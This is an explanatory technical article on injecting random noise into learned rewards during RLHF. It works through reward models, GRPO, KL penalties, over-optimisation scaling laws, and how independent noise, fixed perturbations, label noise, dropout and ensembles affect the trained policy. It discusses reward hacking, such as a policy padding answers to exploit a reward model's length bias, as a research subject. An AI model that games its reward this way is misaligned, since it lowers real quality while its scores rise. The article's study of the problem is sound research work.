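# Adding noise to a learned reward to limit over-optimisation

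## What problem is noise in the reward meant to solve?

Reward noise injection means adding random numbers to the scores from which an AI system learns. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human or AI judgements of quality, and use its output as the reward. The imitation is never perfect, and under long training the system tends to find the reward model's errors, so that its score keeps rising while the real quality of its output falls. Some researchers have proposed adding noise to the reward in the hope that it will obscure these errors too much for the system to fit them.

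### From comparisons to a score

Most work on learned rewards concerns language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example requests and good answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Next, annotators compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model on this preference data. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The standard version of this procedure comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

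The reward model is usually a language model too, with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the end of a response into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that an annotator prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}.$$

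If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The comparisons constrain scores only for responses like those the annotators saw, and scores for very different responses are extrapolations.

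### How the score changes the policy

In reinforcement learning the system under training is the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the usual treatment takes a whole response as one action. A training step samples some prompts, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The direction of that change is the policy gradient:

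$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward it receives. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable. The advantage, $A(x,y)$, is the response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Each response moves the weights in proportion to its advantage, making the response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

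To derive the formula, write the average reward as a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the sum is therefore an average over sampled responses of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. The algorithm uses the reward model's score only as a number and never differentiates the reward model, which strongly affects what noise on the score can do.

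If the raw reward replaces the advantage, the formula still gives the correct gradient on average, but its estimates vary widely between batches. Subtracting a baseline, such as the mean reward for the prompt, reduces this variation. It doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. This is because the response probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average.

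Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced and used for its reasoning models, gets its baseline by sampling. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward model gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and response $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

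where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages come to −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Now suppose that the four are nearly identical in quality and score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06. The advantages are exactly the same. Division by the standard deviation discards the absolute size of the differences, so a group in which the reward model barely distinguishes the responses moves the policy as hard as one in which it separates them clearly. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation in score, and discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out.

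One more term usually belongs to the objective. The policy starts from a capable language model, and developers do not want training to wreck it, so they charge the policy for moving away:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that were improbable under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. This KL penalty is the standard way to limit over-optimisation of the reward, but developers who train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, often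 switch it off.

### When the score and the quality part company

People who trained against reward models had long seen scores rise while answers got worse, but measuring the effect took many human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, and later studies copy their set-up. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy against a small model's score, the proxy score, and used the large model's score, the gold score, only for measurement. Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy score while the gold score falls. Many researchers also call this reward hacking.

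Gao and colleagues applied pressure to the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights alone, samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$; for best-of-n the divergence has a closed form, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

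$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and are unrelated to the KL coefficient above. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and declines more slowly. It cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as acknowledged in the paper.

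These are empirical fits with no theory behind their exact shape. However, the researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and it still fit when they checked it up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

A larger proxy reward model lowered $\beta$ smoothly, so the gold score rose higher before it began to fall. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.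 They looked much more alike when compared by proxy score.

In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was about the same as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. Still, if the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, only stops the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, there is reason to look for a method that changes the curve.

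Gold scores rise and then fall on average over many prompts, but a single prompt can behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy was a small one, with 12 million parameters. At $n=10$ the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At $n=100$ the winner was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and over-optimisation was visible because the proxy score had risen to 0.90 while the gold score had fallen to −0.34. But at $n=30{,}000$ the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also only a model, and the experiment doesn't measure how its scores differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

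Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and 2026 work on a method named Rubric Dropout replicated it for language models. In the newest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew like $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise (for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well). They tested best-of-n and a reweighting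 of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

In the theoretical model that accompanies the experiments, squaring the number of comparisons $M$ raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%. The model also implies that the useful amount of divergence grows with $\log M$, and that going further risks over-optimisation. Buying more data is therefore an expensive way to delay over-optimisation, and adding noise is appealing because it takes only a line of code and a random number generator.

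### Which errors turn the curve down

"Noise" has several meanings in this literature, and the case for reward noise injection depends on keeping them apart. A reward model is already inaccurate before anyone adds randomness to it. Gao and colleagues asked what sort of inaccuracy could produce their curves, and began with the simplest: a proxy score $\hat X$ that equals the gold score $X$ plus an error $Z$ unrelated to it. If both are normally distributed, then among responses with proxy score $\hat x$ the average gold score is

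$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

Take $X$ and $Z$ with equal variance and an average of zero. A response that scores 2 on the proxy is then worth 1 on average, because half of the selection pressure went into picking lucky errors. That is a disappointment, but the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Patternless error of this kind makes optimisation less efficient and never makes it harmful. (The result does need well-behaved errors; a distribution with occasional enormous ones could break it.)

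The curve generally turns down only if the error follows a pattern. In the paper's example, the longer of the responses that annotators compared was usually the better one. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and keeps rewarding it at lengths where extra words no longer help. A policy trained against this model drifts towards long answers, beyond the range where the correlation held, and gains proxy score by padding. Gao and colleagues had seen such very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments. They attribute most of the downturn, and most of the $\beta$ term, to errors that appear once the policy has moved outside the reward model's training data.

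Such errors are stable because a reward model with fixed weights gives the same response the same score every time. If it overrates long answers, it does so in every batch, and their advantages come out a little too high throughout training. The policy can learn the error because these small effects add up. Noise that a developer adds on purpose is drawn afresh each time a response is scored, so it can favour a long answer on one step and a short one on the next.

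An annotator may click the wrong response by chance, but once the reward model trains on that label, any error it learns stays in the reward throughout policy training. Aouad and colleagues tested this case by drawing noisy labels once and keeping them fixed, with 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differing from the noiseless version. The peak gold score still grew with data in roughly the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. This result gives some evidence about how reward models cope with inconsistent annotators, but none about the effect of adding noise to the scores afterwards.

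Deliberately adding noise increases $\operatorname{Var}(Z)$ in the formula above, which makes the proxy a worse guide to real quality. The noise can therefore help only if it reduces the policy's ability to exploit the patterned errors by more than it reduces the policy's ability to improve real quality.

### Why noise became a candidate

The reason to think noise might help comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce known target values. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training examples too closely and then do badly on new ones. Gao and colleagues point out that this overfitting is a special case of over-optimisation, because the score on a finite training set is a proxy for general performance, and optimising the proxy too hard makes general performance worse. The usual remedy is a regulariser, an addition to training that discourages undesirable solutions.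 The simplest kind is a penalty. Training minimises $E+\lambda\Omega$ instead of the error $E$, where $\Omega$ is large for undesirable solutions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL penalty has this form, with distance from the starting policy as $\Omega$.

Random disturbance can do a similar job. Dropout, a common technique for training neural networks, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Any unit may be missing, so the network cannot rely on a single one for its output. The hope is that a policy will likewise not come to depend on one narrow feature of the reward model if the reward for that feature varies randomly. Early proposals to add noise to the reward concerned control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and later work extended the idea to language and image models.

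For noise on a network's inputs there is an exact result. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network $f$ that should map an input $x$ to a target $t$, with a small random disturbance $\xi$ added to the input afresh each time. Let $\xi$ have mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. With a single input, the argument goes as follows. For small $\xi$, the output $f(x+\xi)$ is close to $f(x)+\xi f'(x)+\tfrac12\xi^2f''(x)$. Put this into the squared error $(f(x+\xi)-t)^2$ and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi$ vanish, since $\xi$ is zero on average, but terms with $\xi^2$ survive, and what remains is

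$$(f(x)-t)^2+\eta^2 f'(x)^2+\text{a term proportional to }\eta^2\,(f(x)-t)\,f''(x).$$

Bishop showed that, to this order of accuracy, the last term vanishes at the minimum, because $f(x)$ there equals the average of the targets and the differences $f(x)-t$ cancel. The middle term remains. It penalises the squared slope of the network, with a strength set by the variance of the noise. When the noise is small, training on noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to training on clean inputs with a penalty on steepness, which discourages the network from bending sharply to pass through every data point. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) compared noise with explicit penalties, early stopping and the choice of architecture, and argued for explicit penalties in most practical applications.

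The analogy is easy to state. A policy that exploits a reward model has found a sharp, narrow feature of the score; noise blurs sharp features in supervised learning; so noise on the reward should blur the exploit. But the penalty in Bishop's derivation came from a particular place. The noise passed through the function $f$, and the slope of $f$ turned it into a charge. Put the noise on the target instead, so that the network sees $t+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ zero on average, and the average squared error becomes

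$$(f(x)-t)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The extra term does not contain $f$, so it raises the error by the same amount for every network, steep or flat, and does not affect which one training selects. Bishop notes in passing that, with enough data, a network averages over noise on its targets and learns the underlying trend.

Adding noise to a reward looks more like adding noise to a training target than to an input. The policy gradient multiplies by the score but never differentiates it, so noise added to the finished score doesn't depend on how sharply the reward model reacts to changes in the response. Perturbing the response before the reward model reads it would be closer to what Bishop analysed, because the change in score would then depend on that sensitivity. However, policy training differs from least-squares fitting. It takes a finite number of noisy steps, each of which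 changes the responses that the next step will sample, and GRPO divides by a standard deviation that the added noise also increases. Bishop's result therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit from reward noise, and the effect has to be worked out from the policy gradient itself.

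## Does zero-mean noise change what the policy is trained to maximise?

The simplest kind of noise, a fresh random number added to each score, does not change what the policy is trained to maximise. Training raises the policy's average reward over many responses, which also averages the noise in their scores. If that noise averages to zero for every response, every policy's average reward is unchanged, so the same policy is still the best. Other kinds of noise can change the target, depending on where the randomness enters and how often training redraws it.

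The policy can learn to exploit an error in the reward only if the error keeps favouring the same responses, or similar ones.

| Kind of noise | How often it changes | What the policy maximises on average | Can the policy learn to exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on the score | At every scoring | The original score | No |
| Group-shared offset | Once per prompt and training step | The original score | No |
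| Fixed perturbation of the score | Never | The score plus the perturbation | Yes |
| Dropout in the reward model, or a random ensemble member | At every scoring or training step | The average score over all dropout masks or members | Only errors that survive the averaging |
| Noise in the preference labels | Never, once the reward model exists | The score of a model fitted to noisy labels | Yes, wherever the labels misled the reward model |

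### Independent noise and the policy gradient

Suppose that the policy trains on $r(x,y)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on the response. The policy gradient splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

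For a fixed prompt and response, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is constant, so averaging over the noise makes the noise term in the gradient $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$. This holds for every response, so it also holds for the average over responses, and the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, a method that adds noise to rule-based rewards for mathematics, prove the same result. Their proof writes the noise part as a product, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, and they set it to zero because the noise has mean zero. In fact the other factor is zero too, by the identity that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses to justify baselines:

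$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

The result requires the noise to have the same mean for every response to a given prompt. Noise with a mean of 5 would therefore leave the expected gradient as correct as noise with a mean of zero would.

Some realistic noise fails this condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) studies rewards that a faulty channel swaps for one another with fixed probabilities. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the channel flips them 20% of the time, a response worth 1 receives 0.8 on average and a response worth 0 receives 0.2. The mean error is therefore −0.2 for the good response and +0.2 for the bad one. The expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. (With more than two reward levels, swaps can even put the averages in the wrong order.) If the error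 rates are known, the observed rewards can be corrected to restore the original averages. In this example, an observed 1 counts as 4/3 and an observed 0 as −1/3, so the good response receives $0.8\times\tfrac43-0.2\times\tfrac13=1$ on average and the bad one receives 0.

The noise does make each individual gradient estimate less reliable. It adds the vector $\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the contribution of each sampled response. This vector has mean zero, so its variance, summed over all the policy's weights, is its average squared length:

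$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon^2\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\big]=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2.$$

The equality holds because $\varepsilon$ is independent of the response, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. For the same reason, the noise is uncorrelated with the rest of the gradient, so its variance adds to the variance from sampling responses. A batch of $n$ independent samples divides the added variance by $n$. The added variance does not depend on the reward, so the noise disturbs the policy as much on a prompt where all responses deserve the same score as on one where they differ widely.

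Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the result to tasks in which a policy takes $H$ actions in a row and receives a noisy reward for each. The expected gradient is again unchanged. The added variance is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W_H^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of independent runs through the task, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one that gives later rewards less weight, and $W_H^2$ is the average, over runs, of the largest squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ in a run. With a single action and no later rewards, the bound reduces to $\sigma^2W_H^2/K$, in line with the calculation above.

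All of this applies to the plain policy gradient, where the score multiplies the gradient directly. Algorithms that standardise or clip noisy scores need a separate analysis.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

An unchanged gradient suggests an unchanged optimum, but it is worth deriving the optimum directly, because one might expect noise to blur it. With a KL penalty, the task for a single prompt is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that sum to one and maximise

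$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

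Rearranging gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all responses. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a Bayesian update. The starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training moves the policy towards the posterior.

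Adding independent zero-mean noise to the reward does not change the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The reward enters the objective only through the sum $\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, which the noise turns into $\sum_y\pi(y)\,(r(y)+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon])$. These sums are equal when $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0$, and the KL term does not contain the reward, so the objective remains the same function of $\pi$. Increasing $\sigma$ therefore does not flatten the target, whereas increasing $\beta$ would, by pulling it back towards the starting policy.

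Whether zero-mean noise changes the objective depends on whether the noise is redrawn during training. If a developer draws a perturbation $\delta(y)$ once and keeps it, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)+\delta(y))/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, adding 0.3 to one response's reward multiplies that response's weight by $e^3$, or about 20.

### An example with two responses

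Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A is good, with a gold score of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Response B is bad, with a gold score of 0, but the reward model gives it a proxy score of 1.2. The policy starts by choosing each half the time, so its average gold score is 0.5.

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the proxy always writes B, and its gold score is 0. With a penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy favours B by odds of $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx7.4$ to one, so it writes A only 12% of the time. Over-optimisation has raised the average proxy score from 1.10 to 1.18 and lowered the average gold score from 0.5 to 0.12.

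Independent noise of any size changes none of these targets. A's score still averages 1 and B's still averages 1.2, whether $\sigma$ is 0.1 or 100. The noise changes only how many samples it takes to tell them apart. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls the policy, so that it writes A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the average reward is then $p(1-p)(1-1.2)$, which is $-0.05$ at $p=0.5$, so the update pushes the policy away from A, the good response. The squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ there is 0.25 for either response, so noise with $\sigma=1$ adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to the gradient from one sample, ten times the size of the average gradient. Averaging over 100 samples reduces the noise to 0.05, the same size as the average gradient, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to a tenth of that, so the policy still reaches B, but more erratically.

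Timor and colleagues also analyse errors that do not average out. Let the training reward be the true reward plus a fixed function $b$ of the situation and the action, and let $B(\theta)$ be the average amount that the policy earns from $b$. Then the mean squared error of the gradient estimate, measured against the true gradient $g$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g-g\|^2=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big]+\|\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\|^2,$$

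where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one run and $\tilde g$ the average over $K$. More runs shrink only the variance. In the example, the gold scores give a gradient of +0.25 and the proxy scores give −0.05, so the reward model's error contributes −0.30. Its squared contribution is 0.09, whatever the number of samples. Noise with $\sigma=1$ adds 0.0025 at 100 samples, so it makes the estimate slightly worse and leaves the part that causes over-optimisation intact.

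A fixed perturbation, however, can change what the policy is trained to maximise. Suppose A and B each receive a separate random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and both numbers stay the same throughout training. The order reverses if A's number exceeds B's by more than 0.2. For normally distributed numbers, this happens 8% of the time at $\sigma=0.1$ and 44% of the time at $\sigma=1$, and the probability stays below one half however large $\sigma$ becomes. When the order reverses, the policy learns to write the good response, but only by luck. If the reward model had ranked A and B correctly with the same gap, the same perturbation would have spoiled the ranking equally often.

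With many responses, a fixed perturbation also gives the policy new errors to find. Among 1,000 responses with equal scores, the luckiest receives a bonus of about $3.2\sigma$ on average, and a policy trained for long enough without a KL penalty will settle on it. How fast this happens depends on whether similar responses get similar bonuses. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so if every text had an unrelated random bonus, the policy would receive most bonuses only once. The effect would be hard to distinguish from independent noise until the policy began to repeat itself. A smooth perturbation, such as the output of a small random network, gives similar answers similar bonuses, and the policy can learn that pattern in the same way that it learns a reward model's bias towards length.

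Best-of-n is an exception to the rule about independent noise, because it compares scores instead of averaging them. Given one A and one B, best-of-2 always keeps B without noise, but keeps A 44% of the time with noise of $\sigma=1$ on each score. This is an improvement here only because the noise weakens the selection. Choosing at random would do better still, since it would keep A half the time.

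### Offsets shared by a group

Consider one random number $c$ added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. The group mean rises by $c$ as well, so

$$(r_i+c)-\operatorname{mean}(r_1+c,\dots,r_G+c)=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

Adding an offset of 10 to scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives 11, 12, 13 and 16. Their distances from the mean are still −2, −1, 0 and 3, and their standard deviation is unchanged, so such an offset has no effect on any GRPO update.

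An algorithm that does not subtract the mean of the current group keeps the offset. Its average gradient is still correct, but its variance changes. Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and shift every advantage by a constant $\mu$. The variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[(A+\mu)g]=\operatorname{Var}[Ag]+2\mu\operatorname{Cov}[Ag,g]+\mu^2\operatorname{Var}[g].$$

A small shift with the right sign can lower the variance, which is how baselines work. Beyond a certain size, the shift raises the variance because the $\mu^2$ term dominates. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on training models that handle images and text, proves this quadratic growth and gives it as a reason to keep advantages centred on zero. If the offset $c$ is random and averages to zero, the middle term vanishes on average, leaving only the increase from the squared term.

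Subtracting the mean cancels the noise only if the shared draw adds the same amount to every response. If the shared draw is a dropout mask in the reward model, it may raise one response's score and lower another's, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove that difference.

### Noise in the preference labels

Disagreement between annotators puts noise into a reward model before policy training begins. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from earlier work on learning from human feedback, in which annotators agreed with one another in 68% to 72% of cases and with the researchers in 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and the reward model trains on both.

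Unlike noise added to the finished score, purely random label errors would change the target. With very many comparisons, they would mostly compress the scores. Suppose that annotators prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, and that a fifth of the labels flip at random. The observed preference falls to $0.2+0.6\times0.73$, or about 64%, and the fitted score difference falls to 0.57. The better response still scores higher, but if $\beta$ stays the same, the best policy moves less far from its starting point, much as it would with clean labels and a larger penalty.

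In a finite dataset, random label flips do more than compress the learned reward. By chance, more flips will favour one side than the other in some comparisons, and the reward model will learn a preference that nobody holds. This false preference stays fixed while the policy trains, so deliberately adding label noise is very different from redrawing noise during policy training.

### Dropout and ensembles

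Randomness inside the reward model is more promising, because it acts before the score is complete. A developer can apply dropout to the reward model each time it scores a response, or train several reward models and pick one at random each time. We write $r_m(y)$ for the score of response $y$ under draw $m$, where $m$ is the dropout mask or the chosen model.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) that dropout of this kind cannot work. They start with a lemma about training without a penalty. If a generator can take any distribution over outputs, the distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, because moving probability there from a lower-scoring output always raises the average. If several outputs share the highest score, the probability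 can be divided among them, but no other output receives any.

Then they add dropout. The generator now maximises an average over both outputs and masks. The mask doesn't depend on the output, so one can average over masks first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[r_m(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\bar r(y)\big],\qquad \bar r(y)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[r_m(y)\big].$$

The averaged reward $\bar r$ is a deterministic function of the output, so the lemma applies to it as it does to any other reward, and the generator collapses onto the output that maximises $\bar r$. Jena and colleagues give this explanation for a result in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), where an image model lost its diversity despite 95% dropout in its reward model.

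The averaging step is sound, and it applies well beyond image models. In every case, the training target depends on the masks only through the average reward $\bar r$. This holds even when training differentiates the reward model, as image methods often do, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. (Noise added to the finished score would have no effect in such training, since its derivative with respect to the image is zero.) With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$.

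Dropout may still help against over-optimisation, because $\bar r$ may be a better reward than the original. This depends on where dropout is applied. Suppose the reward model's score is a weighted sum of its last-layer features, and dropout acts only on those features. Standard dropout scales up the surviving features to compensate for the missing ones, so the average over masks equals the original score. Dropout then adds zero-mean noise whose variance differs between responses, and it cannot change the ranking of A and B by average score. If dropout is applied in earlier layers, non-linear operations follow it, so the average over masks generally differs from the score of the intact network, but the difference is not guaranteed to favour good responses.

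Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores response A at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and response B at 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A policy trained on the first model alone learns to write B. If training picks one of the three at random for each scoring, A averages 1.0 and B averages 0.6, so the policy learns to write A. Averaging dilutes an error that only one model makes. If all three had overrated B, perhaps because longer answers usually won in the comparisons they were all trained on, the average would have overrated it too. The benefit comes from the averaging, not the noise. Using the mean of the three scores for every response gives the same target with less variance, so the only advantage of picking a model at random is that it requires one evaluation instead of three.

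The other weakness in the argument is its definition of failure. Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as a model producing only a very small subset of the possible outputs, and they conclude that it comes from maximising expected reward, however good the reward is. That is right for loss of diversity. Korbak and colleagues likewise point out that, without a KL penalty, a language model trained on a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would still repeat the single best text. The gold score would then be at its maximum, so a policy can collapse without any over-optimisation. In the two-response example with $\beta=0.1$, over-optimisation occurs without collapse, since the policy still writes both responses but its gold score has fallen by three quarters. Jena and colleagues' proof therefore shows that dropout cannot cure collapse when there is no penalty, but dropout's effect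 on the gold score still depends on how well $\bar r$ ranks the responses.

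## How can noise change the trained policy even if it averages to zero?

Independent noise that averages to zero doesn't change the average plain policy gradient, which uses the score only as a multiplier. Most training code also uses the score in other ways. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation and then clips large updates, some developers pass the score through a curved function, and best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring response. The average result of each operation on noisy scores generally differs from its result on the average score, so the noise can change the outcome.

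### Division by the group's spread

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores in a group before anyone adds noise. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises it to about $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, because the variances of independent quantities add. GRPO then divides by this larger number, so the part of each advantage that comes from the original scores shrinks by a factor of about

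$$c=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

The approximation is good for large groups and fluctuates in small ones. The factor $c$ is also the correlation between the noisy scores and the original ones. Standardised advantages always have a mean square of 1, so noise fills whatever share the signal loses. Noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 has $\sigma=0.029$, which gives these values:

| Spread of original scores, $s$ | Signal factor, $c$ | Share of the squared advantages that is noise |
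|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.029 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

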